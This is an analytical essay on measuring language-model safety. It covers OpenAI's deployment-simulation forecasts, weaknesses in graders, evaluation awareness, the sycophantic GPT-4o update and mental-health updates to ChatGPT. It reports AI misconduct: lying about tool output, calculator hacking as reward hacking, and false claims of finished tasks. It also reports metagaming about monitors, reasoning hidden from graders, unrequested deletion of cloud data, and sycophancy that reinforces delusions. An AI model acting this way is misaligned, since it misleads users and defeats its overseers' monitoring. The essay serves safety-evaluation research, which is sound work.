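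The total also depends on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) multiplies failure rates by the number of queries in the same way and finds that the ratios between models change when failures include all non-refusals instead of only harmful answers.

### Severity and what people do with the answer

Weighting by prevalence alone makes a common minor harm count more than a rare serious one. Claude 3 Opus refused 85% of prompts and Llama 3 8B refused 83% when the four categories above are weighted equally. When they are weighted by prevalence, Opus would give about 2,000 non-refusals per 100,000 queries and Llama about 1,370, so Llama looks safer. The paper says its weighting preserves model rankings, but this is true only within a single category.

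Llama's advantage comes entirely from sexual content. Llama refused less often than Opus in the other three categories, including self-harm. Whether Llama is safer therefore depends on how much worse it is to help with self-harm than to write erotica, and a count of queries can't measure that difference.

The paper's copyright example adds severity and consequences to the calculation. It uses a platform with 3.65 million queries a year. About 1% of queries are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, the model fails on 0.6% of those, and 0.2% of failures lead to legal action. That gives about 0.44 cases a year. At $31,591 per case, the expected annual cost is around $14,000, which the paper rounds to $10,000. The paper presents this only as an order-of-magnitude illustration, and the 1% figure is probably too high because many of those attempts have nothing to do with copyright.

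The cost per case is probably too low, though. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, so it represents a typical award. An expected cost requires the ordinary average, which a few very large awards can pull well above the typical one. If the awards are log-normally distributed, the spread the paper reports implies an ordinary average of about $400,000 and an expected annual cost of nearly $180,000. Medical harm may follow a similar pattern, with a few fatal errors outweighing hundreds of minor ones.

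A dangerous answer causes harm only if it also influences what someone does. Suppose users followed one in ten of the old chatbot's 600 dangerous answers, and follow one in five of the new one's 900 because it sounds more confident. The number of people acting on dangerous advice would rise from 60 to 180, even though the failure rate had halved. Those 180 people could still suffer less harm in total than the 60 if the new chatbot's mistakes mostly caused upset stomachs and the old one's caused internal bleeding.

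## Forecasts of GPT-5 misbehaviour checked against real traffic

A failure rate from a safety test helps estimate harm only if it tracks what the model does in real conversations. Outsiders can rarely check this, because companies keep those conversations private. In June 2026, OpenAI published *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, in which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues forecast how often new versions of ChatGPT would misbehave and then measured how often they did.

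### Replaying old conversations with a new model

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. They give an unreleased model real conversations that people had with its predecessor and see how it replies. GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, so its forecast took five steps:

1. Draw user messages at random from conversations with GPT-5.2. Keep each conversation up to that message (the prefix) and delete the rest.
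2. Have GPT-5.4 write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Freeze a grader prompt for each kind of misbehaviour and have GPT-5 Thinking apply it to the new replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
5. After the release, apply the same graders to GPT-5.4's real replies. The share they flag is the production rate, which the forecast should match.

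If the grader flags 12 of 100,000 replayed replies and later 18 of 100,000 real ones, the forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The researchers divide the larger rate by the smaller, so overestimates and underestimates count equally.

The analysis covered about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The sample includes only ChatGPT users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It also excludes temporary chats, business accounts and any conversation with an attached file, so it can't show, for example, how ChatGPT responds to an uploaded blood test.

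The graders tracked 20 categories. Eleven cover content that OpenAI disallows, such as hate or unsafe help with self-harm. The other nine mostly cover dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing a tool's output or falsely claiming to have finished a task. For those nine, the graders also read the model's private reasoning.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind; the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts were retrospective. Williams and colleagues registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the production results.

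### Two cheaper forecasts

A forecast is worth the trouble only if it beats simpler ones. Williams and colleagues compared theirs with two.

Challenging Prompts is the test that OpenAI already used for launch decisions. It consists of real prompts that had drawn bad replies from earlier models. If a new model fails more of them than its predecessor did, the natural forecast is that it will also misbehave more in use. The test covers nine of the disallowed-content categories. To turn its results into production rates, the researchers fitted a line for each category:

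log(production rate) = α × log(failure rate on the test) + β

The line was fitted to only three earlier models, and a line with two adjustable numbers passes close to almost any three points that rise or fall together. A poor forecast from it may therefore be due more to the shortage of data than to the prompts.

The second rival is simpler still. It assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one.

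### Twelve of thirteen

The nine categories and three releases give 27 comparisons in which both the simulation and Challenging Prompts predicted whether a production rate would rise or fall.

| Change in the production rate | Comparisons | Simulation right | Challenging Prompts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 | 7 |
| Less than 1.5 times | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| All | 27 | 20 | 16 |

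The study's headline figures of 92% and 54% come from the first row. The Decoder reports the 92% in its key points but omits the condition that the rate had to change by at least 1.5 times. The condition matters because a developer can't apply it before a release, when the real change is still unknown. Someone who sees a forecast of a rise or fall should expect it to be right about 74% of the time, the figure in the last row.

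The simulation's lead in the first row also comes from just two categories, extremism and violent wrongdoing. They account for all five comparisons in which the simulation was right and Challenging Prompts was wrong. In the three extremism comparisons, no model had failed any of the prompts, so Challenging Prompts predicted no change, which the researchers counted as an error each time. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 comparisons and Challenging Prompts in 7. The violent-wrongdoing prompts were more misleading, because they twice indicated that a new model had become worse when its production rate had fallen by more than a third.

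Challenging Prompts still has a real weakness, because a test that every model passes can't be used to predict a rise. Extremist content rose more than fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, though only to 4.6 replies per 100,000. But the evidence doesn't show that the simulation is better in every case. For GPT-5.2, both methods predicted less disallowed sexual content, but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000.

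### No better than assuming the old rate

Predicting the size of a rate is harder than predicting its direction. Across all three releases, the forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the production rates on a logarithmic scale. But some kinds of misbehaviour are always a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the production rates. For GPT-5.4, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 when GPT-5.2's old rates are used as the forecast. The median error is a factor of about 1.5 for both.

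The formal test gave the same answer. The researchers scored each forecast by how surprising the actual number of flagged replies would be if the forecast were true. The simulation beat the old rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). These are some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies:

| Category | Old rate (GPT-5.2) | Forecast | Production rate |
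|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In the first row, the rate of lying about tools tripled, and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. The scoring rule gives common behaviours the most weight, so this success and the miss on fabricated facts nearly cancel in the overall score. The miss on calculator hacking accounts for most of what remains.

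Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on larger changes, which matter more. Its forecast was closer to the new rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least 1.5 times, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed by less. This split somewhat favours the simulation, because the old rate is necessarily a worse forecast the more the rate changes.

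The simulation's rates were closer to those in real traffic than the Challenging Prompts estimates were in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers calculated that p-value after correcting an error in the Challenging Prompts estimates. They found the error after seeing the results, and they say the p-value should not count as confirmation. The March forecasts, the only ones they made before the release, also had the better average score, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

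### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 had a new fault: it sometimes used its web-browsing tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Williams and colleagues call this calculator hacking. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns credit in training without doing what the credit was for. This behaviour probably hurt few people, but a user who believes that ChatGPT looked something up may trust the answer more.

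The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the production rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. That was triple the old rate of 11.0, whereas a developer relying on the forecast would have expected the problem to almost disappear. The researchers acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the forecasts.

Calculator hacking is also the paper's best evidence that a simulation can reveal new problems. The automated search found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1, and the real traffic used for the replay did not have to contain it. But this was only one fairly common behaviour, and the search was retrospective.

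For GPT-5.4, the search of real conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, assuming the search never misses a type that appears at least ten times. Nobody has tested that assumption broadly. Even if it holds, a simulation will probably miss much rarer failures. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing at all in a simulation of 1 million.

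### Where the errors came from

A forecast can fail because people talk to the new model about different things, or because the replay differs from the real product. To separate the two, the researchers also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. If r(A→B) is the rate when model A answers prefixes from model B's traffic, then

r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4→5.2) / r(5.4→5.4)] × [r(5.4→5.4) / r(5.4)]

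The left side compares the forecast with the production rate. In the first bracket, only the conversations change, while the model and the replay software stay the same. The second bracket compares the replay with the real product, using conversations from the same source.

Suppose the forecast is 10, the replay on GPT-5.4's own conversations gives 20, and the production rate is 60. The change in conversations contributed a factor of 2 and the unrealistic replay a factor of 3, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 6. If the production rate were 10 instead, the two errors would cancel and the forecast would match it exactly.

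The largest errors came mainly from the replay. With a perfectly realistic replay, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because a company can repair its software, even though it can't know in advance what users will ask.

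The conversations still matter, because rates changed a great deal even while the same model was in use. In the typical category, rates varied more between weeks of one deployment than they changed from one model to the next. OpenAI adjusts the instructions it gives a deployed model, which may explain some of this variation, but chance probably explains more. If the 200,000 GPT-5 conversations were spread evenly over 14 weeks, a fault that affects 10 in 100,000 replies would appear once or twice a week. A developer who compared the week before a release with the week after could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the new model. The researchers suggest drawing prefixes from the most recent traffic, which they had not done for these forecasts.

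### Tests that look like tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would with real users. Replayed conversations should give it fewer clues than standard tests do. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.2 respond to real conversations, replayed ones and several standard tests, then had separate copies of GPT-5.2 read the transcripts.

The last column of the table covers metagaming. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI defines it as reasoning about how a task is graded or monitored, whether or not the model believes it is being tested.

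| Source of the transcripts | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming against overseers | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME (a mathematics exam) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across the standard tests, the detector recognised 98.9% to 100% of transcripts as tests. This shows that the tests are easy to recognise when a model is asked to classify them, but not that the model noticed while it was working or behaved differently as a result. The detector mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. It recognised nearly every AIME transcript, though GPT-5.2 had rarely mentioned oversight while solving the problems. But in the scheming tests, the model often did reason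 about being tested, and the monitors judged that this sometimes influenced its decisions.

Many of the conversations in the 5.4% seem to come from people trying out ChatGPT's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork, so the figure does not mean that real users should fear a model that thinks it is being tested. The last two columns would also miss a model that reasons silently about being tested.

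Evaluation awareness also can't easily explain why the simulation beat Challenging Prompts. Those prompts come from real traffic too, and OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) states that tests of this kind don't have the problem. The likelier explanation is that the simulation uses ordinary traffic, while Challenging Prompts is a small selection of old failures.

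Coding agents are harder to replay because they read files, run programs and change systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the damage the simulation is meant to predict, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the tools' responses, with access to the original transcript and a copy of the code. When GPT-5.4 was given a real and a simulated transcript and asked to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% that perfect realism would give. However, the researchers had tuned the simulator against that judge. With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was about 42% in two later tests.

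OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a September release, gives a clearer warning. In simulated coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated 9.6% of the time, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several other models had produced that traffic, so Astra may just mention the possibility of evaluation more often than they do. Replaying Astra's own coding traffic would show whether that explains the gap. Until then, the close match for ChatGPT conversations isn't good evidence of a close match for agents.

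### Old public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Misbehaviour rates forecast from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

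Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and called the predictions surprisingly accurate. About 95% fell within a factor of 11 of the production rate. If the forecast is 10 cases per 100,000, the production rate could therefore be anywhere from about 1 to 110. This accuracy is enough to separate common faults from rare ones, but not to show that a new model is slightly safer.

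Six categories that Sheahan and Carroll link to agentic work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task, had forecast errors about 37 times as large as the other categories. Most WildChat conversations are short, and the models behind them didn't carry out long tasks with tools. One encouraging exception was calculator hacking, which GPT-5.1 did about as often on WildChat prompts as in real traffic.

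Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare companies. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four developers, to 10,000 prompts and asked GPT-5.4 Thinking whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates long artificial conversations to provoke serious misconduct such as deception or resistance to oversight. The rankings of these 11 models on the two measures had a correlation of 0.973, which is what results if one model moves two places and the two it passes each move one.

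Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and don't know which is right. Ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs how a model behaves when the stakes are high. If so, a simple public test could replace an elaborate one. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary faults, such as invented facts and badly judged refusals, in which case the agreement would be weak evidence about dangerous behaviour.

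The second explanation seems safer for now. Developers have been reducing both everyday and dangerous faults over time, so two rankings of old and new models would agree even if the two kinds of fault were unrelated. Comparing models released in the same month would be more informative.

The judge and some of the models also came from the same company, which Sheahan and Carroll compare to marking one's own homework. Replacing the judge with o3 barely changed the order of the 15 models, but OpenAI made o3 too, so this check can't rule out family bias. Petri's results are a better check because they came from another company's tool.

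### The same grader on both sides

Freezing the graders was a sensible precaution against judge drift, but it also means the check can't reveal errors the graders make in both the forecasts and the real-traffic measurements.

Suppose a grader catches half of all harassing replies and wrongly flags 20 harmless ones in every 100,000. The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for an old model and two possible successors, assuming a perfectly realistic simulation.

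| | Old model | New model that misbehaves less | New model that is harder to catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassing replies | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Share that the grader catches | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Caught | 20 | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Forecast | 40 | 25 | 30 |
| Measured production rate | 40 | 25 | 30 |

Every forecast matches the production data exactly, but both differ from the real change in misbehaviour. For the model that misbehaves less, measured misbehaviour falls by 38%, while actual misbehaviour falls by 75%. For the model whose misbehaviour is harder to detect, the forecast and the production data both show a 25% improvement, although there was no real improvement.

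Misbehaviour could realistically become harder to catch, because the graders rely on the model's written reasoning to identify several kinds of dishonesty. A model that stopped writing down its intentions would look more honest both before and after release. Something similar happened in Google's training run with the misplaced penalty, where the model learned not to mention its shortcuts.

OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier safety reports, but some have known weaknesses. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) warns that removing personal details from conversations may make the grader wrongly flag facts as fabricated, and the next report describes that grader as less precise than others. Fabricated facts were the largest single reason that the simulation failed to beat the old rate for GPT-5.4, so a faulty grader may have made the method look worse than it is.

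Human labels would help if people labelled both replayed and real replies, including some that the grader didn't flag. Random sampling would be impractical at these rates. If 40 replies in 100,000 are harassing, a reviewer would have to read 2,500 on average to find one. Reviewers could instead oversample replies that a second, unrelated judge rates as suspicious, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

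### Later forecasts that nobody could check

OpenAI has kept using the method, but it did not properly test its next ChatGPT forecasts, which were for GPT-5.5. The April 2026 card for GPT-5.5 described the forecasts as experimental and acknowledged that they sometimes had significant biases. By July, when OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) appeared, the company had changed its simulation software too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with production.

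Comparing the two cards' harassment forecasts directly would be misleading. In April, OpenAI forecast that 56 of every 100,000 GPT-5.5 replies would break its harassment policy. In July, it forecast 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 85% lower. But when OpenAI ran both models through the July software, harassment was not among the categories with a statistically significant change, so most of the apparent improvement probably came from the change in measurement. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping the old software until it had checked the last forecast made with it.

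In the July comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol produced 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and about 40% fewer disallowed replies on mental health. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 0.1 and didn't correct for the number of categories, so about one in ten categories would show a change by chance even if nothing had changed.

The coding forecasts have better support. Simulations of work inside OpenAI predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. When the company monitored its employees' real use of Sol, it saw increases of similar size. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reported these findings as a warning about the model, which seems fair.

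For GPT-6 Astra, the simulation predicted an improvement. On 54,218 coding tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as this serious, compared with 73 of Sol's, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was shorter and gave monitors less evidence of misconduct, so the monitor could have missed some misbehaviour. It is less likely to have missed blatant acts such as deleting data, which a monitor can often recognise from the action alone. Missed misbehaviour is a more plausible explanation for the smaller fall in minor flags, many of which concern deception.

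For disallowed content in ChatGPT, the Astra card relies on Challenging Prompts and gives no simulated forecast.

### Forecasting a behaviour and reducing harm

Thirteen of the 20 production rates rose from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and the simulation correctly predicted several of the larger rises, including the doubling of the rate of hateful content. The method succeeded in those cases, but GPT-5.4's users still received more of this content per reply than GPT-5.2's users had.

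The forecast helps users only if the developer acts on it, such as by retraining the model, adding a filter or delaying the release. OpenAI says simulations have informed its mitigations and deployment decisions, but the study doesn't compare releases that changed because of a forecast with releases that didn't. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the company decided the rise in sexual content still met its safety standard. It responded to the forecast of more overreaching by advising people to supervise the model during long coding tasks. Users who follow that advice may avoid some damage, though nobody has measured how much.

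Acting on a forecast also makes it harder to check. If OpenAI held back a model because the simulation looked bad, there would be no production rate to compare with the forecast. If OpenAI fixed the fault before release, a low production rate could mean that the fix worked or that the forecast was wrong. Replaying the new traffic through the unfixed model would help distinguish these two explanations.

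Even a perfectly accurate production rate measures flagged replies rather than injuries. The harm still depends on how many people use the model and how serious the failures are. Suppose the developer of the medicine chatbot replays last month's conversations with the new version and correctly forecasts that dangerous answers will fall from 6% to 3%. The developer would then know how the chatbot behaves with real users, as far as the grader can tell. No replay can show whether fewer users end up in hospital, because every simulated conversation stops at the chatbot's reply.

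## Two ChatGPT updates, one that passed its tests and one built to improve them

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update passed its tests, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In October, the company updated GPT-5 to respond better to people in mental distress. OpenAI reported that bad responses had fallen sharply, with improvements over the previous version ranging from 39% to 94% across its main measures.

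### Good scores and a model that felt slightly off

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the April update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's replies. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. But in the company's early assessment, together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of the truth or the users' own interests.

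Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Offline evaluations, which score a model on stored test sets, generally looked good. The safety evaluations focused on malicious users, with some tests on topics such as suicide and health. Expert testers talked with the model at length. Some said it "felt" slightly off, though sycophancy wasn't explicitly part of their testing and some were more concerned about tone and style. In an A/B test that tracked ratings, preferences and usage, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it.

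None of the tests that OpenAI used for launch decisions tracked sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company had to weigh good test results against a few testers' impressions. It went with the test results, which it later said was "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because it partly repeated the training signal. Suppose a user tells the medicine chatbot that they feel well and have decided to stop taking warfarin. The user may give a thumbs-up to a reply that praises the decision and a thumbs-down to one that warns about blood clots. A chatbot trained on those ratings will probably earn good ratings when it is tested on users, much as a model can score well when the same judge is used for training and testing. Testing the update on more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

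The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began a full return to the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. It also said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even a fault that lasted a few days could have reached many of them.

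OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests, give expert testers more influence, let volunteers try some models early and announce even small updates. It also said it would block a launch over personality, deception or reliability problems even when the A/B results were good. That last promise is the most useful, because a sycophancy test catches only a fault OpenAI already knows about. Replaying recent conversations before release, as the company later began to do, might also have exposed the change.

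### Measuring sycophancy after the rollback

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed outside comparison of later versions. Another language model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user drawn to conspiracies, pseudoscience or manic plans. It held 14 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, both in the ChatGPT app and through the API, the connection that software developers use. Two research assistants scored each instance of a behaviour from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong) and added up the scores. The table gives the average total per reply.

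| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Referring the user to help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

In the app, GPT-5 was about half as sycophantic as GPT-4o and reinforced delusions 70% less. Testing only the API, as most researchers do, would have shown an 85% fall in reinforced delusions, because GPT-4o behaved much worse there than in the app. Both versions referred app users to help about equally often, but GPT-4o did so mostly in the first few turns and GPT-5 mostly towards the end, when the simulated user was further into the delusion.

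The GPT-4o in this test was a later version, so these scores don't measure how sycophantic the April version was. Kirgis and colleagues say GPT-5 still averaged nearly one sycophantic behaviour per turn. Since even a mild instance scores 1, a score of 0.78 means at most 0.78 instances per reply, and fewer if some were strong.

Sycophancy was hard to grade consistently. The two assistants' scores for individual replies had a correlation of only 0.21. GPT-5, which also graded the conversations, agreed with each assistant more than the assistants agreed with each other. The average scores are more reliable than the individual ones because each average covers 280 replies. The main results held whichever grader the researchers used.

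Simulated users may not behave like people who are losing touch with reality. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined about 391,000 real messages from 19 people whose conversations had become delusional. GPT-4o was the model in 81% of the chats and GPT-5 in 12%. GPT-5 still showed sycophancy, but the study had too little data to compare the two models. The 81% figure depends on which model these people were using at the time, so it doesn't measure how dangerous GPT-4o is.

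### One update and three yardsticks

OpenAI released its mental health update on 3 October 2025. More than 170 clinicians helped with the work. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports results for three areas: psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. For each area, it gives an automated test score, an estimate from real traffic and a comparison by clinicians.

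| Measure | Psychosis and mania | Self-harm and suicide | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers in the automated test | 27% → 92% | 77% → 91% | 50% → 97% |
| Fall in failures on that test | 89% | 61% | 94% |
| Estimated fall in failures in real traffic | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired answers according to clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |

The second row follows from the first. For psychosis and mania, failures fell from 73% to 8% of answers, a reduction of 89% ((73 − 8) / 73). Equivalently, acceptable answers rose from 27% to 92%, more than tripling, but that ratio gives little indication of how many bad answers remain.

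Results for self-harm improved least on the automated test but most according to the clinicians, partly because the rows differ in three ways.

| Measure | Compared with | Conversations | Grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test | GPT-5 of 15 August | More than 1,000 hard cases in each area | Language model |
| Real traffic | GPT-5 of 15 August | Those that OpenAI's system detected | OpenAI's own measurement system |
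| Clinicians | GPT-4o | Hard cases, with 507 to 677 reviews in each area | Psychiatrists and psychologists |

The different baseline can't easily explain the gap between 89% and 39%. If all the measures had used the same conversations and the same standard, the new model would have failed 8% of the conversations, the August GPT-5 73%, and GPT-4o only about 13%, since a 39% fall from 13% gives 8%. GPT-4o would then have been far safer than the August GPT-5, but no outside test found a difference nearly that large. The conversations and the graders must therefore account for much of the gap.

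### A test made from the old model's mistakes

The automated tests favoured the new model because of how OpenAI chose the conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company built the new tests around cases its existing models handled badly. This is a sensible way to find room for improvement, but it doesn't sample the new model's own weaknesses.

Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 10 of the same 100 conversations, but only one of those conversations is a failure for both. On a test made of the old model's 10 failures, the old model would fail 100% of the time and the new one 10%. The test would show a 90% drop in the failure rate, even though both models fail equally often in ordinary use.

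The real tests were less extreme, and OpenAI warns that their error rates don't represent normal traffic. On two self-harm tests that OpenAI had run before the update, failures fell by 47% for prompts that express an intent to self-harm and by 44% for requests for instructions, compared with 61% on the new test. The older tests also consist of difficult cases, so they aren't a representative sample either.

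The estimates from real traffic avoid this selection problem and are the best evidence that the update changed what users saw. But OpenAI publishes only how much the failure rates fell, not the rates themselves. The company also used the same detailed guides to teach the model and to measure it. If a guide leaves out a kind of dangerous reply, neither the training nor the measurement will cover it.

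During the same period, OpenAI also expanded access to crisis hotlines and began sending sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It attributes the 65% fall for self-harm to these safeguards together with the new model. Users benefit whatever the cause, but a developer who copied only the model's training shouldn't expect the same result.

Small detection errors matter because these conversations are rare. OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converts these shares into about 560,000 and 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.07% of all users, the number of false alarms would equal the estimated number of users with possible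 signs of psychosis or mania.

### How far the clinicians agreed

The clinicians who compared the models gave an answer the same verdict 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair reliability. These figures include agreement by chance. Kappa, which corrects for it, would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if half the answers were undesired, and between 0.09 and 0.28 if a fifth were.

Disagreement of this size can also make a real improvement look smaller. Suppose the true share of undesired answers fell from 30% to 10%, and each clinician misjudged 15% of answers at random. Two clinicians would then agree 74.5% of the time, which is within OpenAI's range. They would label 36% of the old model's answers undesired and 22% of the new one's, because most errors in judging a good model are acceptable answers labeled undesired. The measured fall would be 39%, compared with a true fall of 67%.

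That happens to match the published figure for psychosis. It shows that the lowest of the three numbers isn't automatically the most accurate, but it doesn't show that the true fall was 67%, because clinicians can disagree about what good care is without either being mistaken. A 39% fall could also mean a drop from about 10% to 6% or from about 50% to 30%, and OpenAI doesn't say where the rates started.

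The clinicians belonged to a network that also wrote ideal responses and advised OpenAI on its approach, so they may share the company's view of what a good answer looks like. But of the three, only their judgment doesn't rely on an automated grader.

### GPT-5 tested by outsiders

An outside group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), had meanwhile sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 of the prompts (53%) and GPT-4o to 52 (43%).

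With so few prompts, chance could explain the difference. If the two sets of answers were separate random samples, the 95% interval would run from GPT-5 being about 3 points better to 22 points worse. Matching the two models' answers prompt by prompt might give a narrower interval. The much larger figure in the headline of Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* seems to measure how often GPT-5 encouraged the user to keep talking, not how often it gave a harmful answer.

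The result also depends on whether a fictional suicide note counts as harmful. GPT-4o refused to write one, but GPT-5 agreed to. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 in "safe completion", which means answering the safe part of a request instead of refusing all of it. MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025) summarises the CCDH's view that this prevents unsafe output less well than refusal. A novelist and a person planning to die might send the same request, so neither policy is right for both.

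OpenAI replied that the CCDH had used the API, which lacks some of the app's protections, and that the results didn't reflect the October improvements. The second point is correct. The CCDH tested the baseline, so its results don't contradict OpenAI's figures for the update.

The first point is less convincing as a defence of GPT-5. In the conversations about delusions, Kirgis and colleagues found that the app made GPT-4o much safer but made little difference to GPT-5. If that also held for the CCDH's prompts, testing in the app would have made GPT-5 look worse compared with GPT-4o.

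A third test of the August model used the app and human graders. JAMA Network's *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts* presented 79 messages with psychotic content and 79 similar but ordinary ones to three versions of ChatGPT on 28 and 29 August 2025. Clinicians rated the replies without knowing which version had written them. According to its summary, all three versions often responded inappropriately, and their confidence intervals overlapped. GPT-5 did better than the free version, but the study doesn't show a clear advantage over GPT-4o.

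The strongest outside evidence for the October update is a result that Kirgis and colleagues present as a warning. Their prompts came from SpiralBench, an earlier benchmark that had tested GPT-5 through the same API address in mid-August. In August, GPT-5's harmful behaviours scored about ten times as high as its helpful ones, but by early October the helpful ones scored higher. A change in the test is unlikely to explain this shift, because GPT-4o's scores hardly changed between the two dates and the same version of GPT-5 graded both runs.

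According to OpenAI's documentation, this model name points to whatever version of GPT-5 ChatGPT is currently using. The 3 October update is therefore the obvious candidate for the cause, though the tests may have begun before it. If the update was the cause, two groups of researchers using the same model name a few weeks apart could have correctly reached opposite conclusions about its safety.

### Safer newer models, with some old failures

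By 2026, newer models were better at handling obvious crises. In August, Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, published results from more than 50,000 simulated conversations with 77 model versions from several companies. The newest models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

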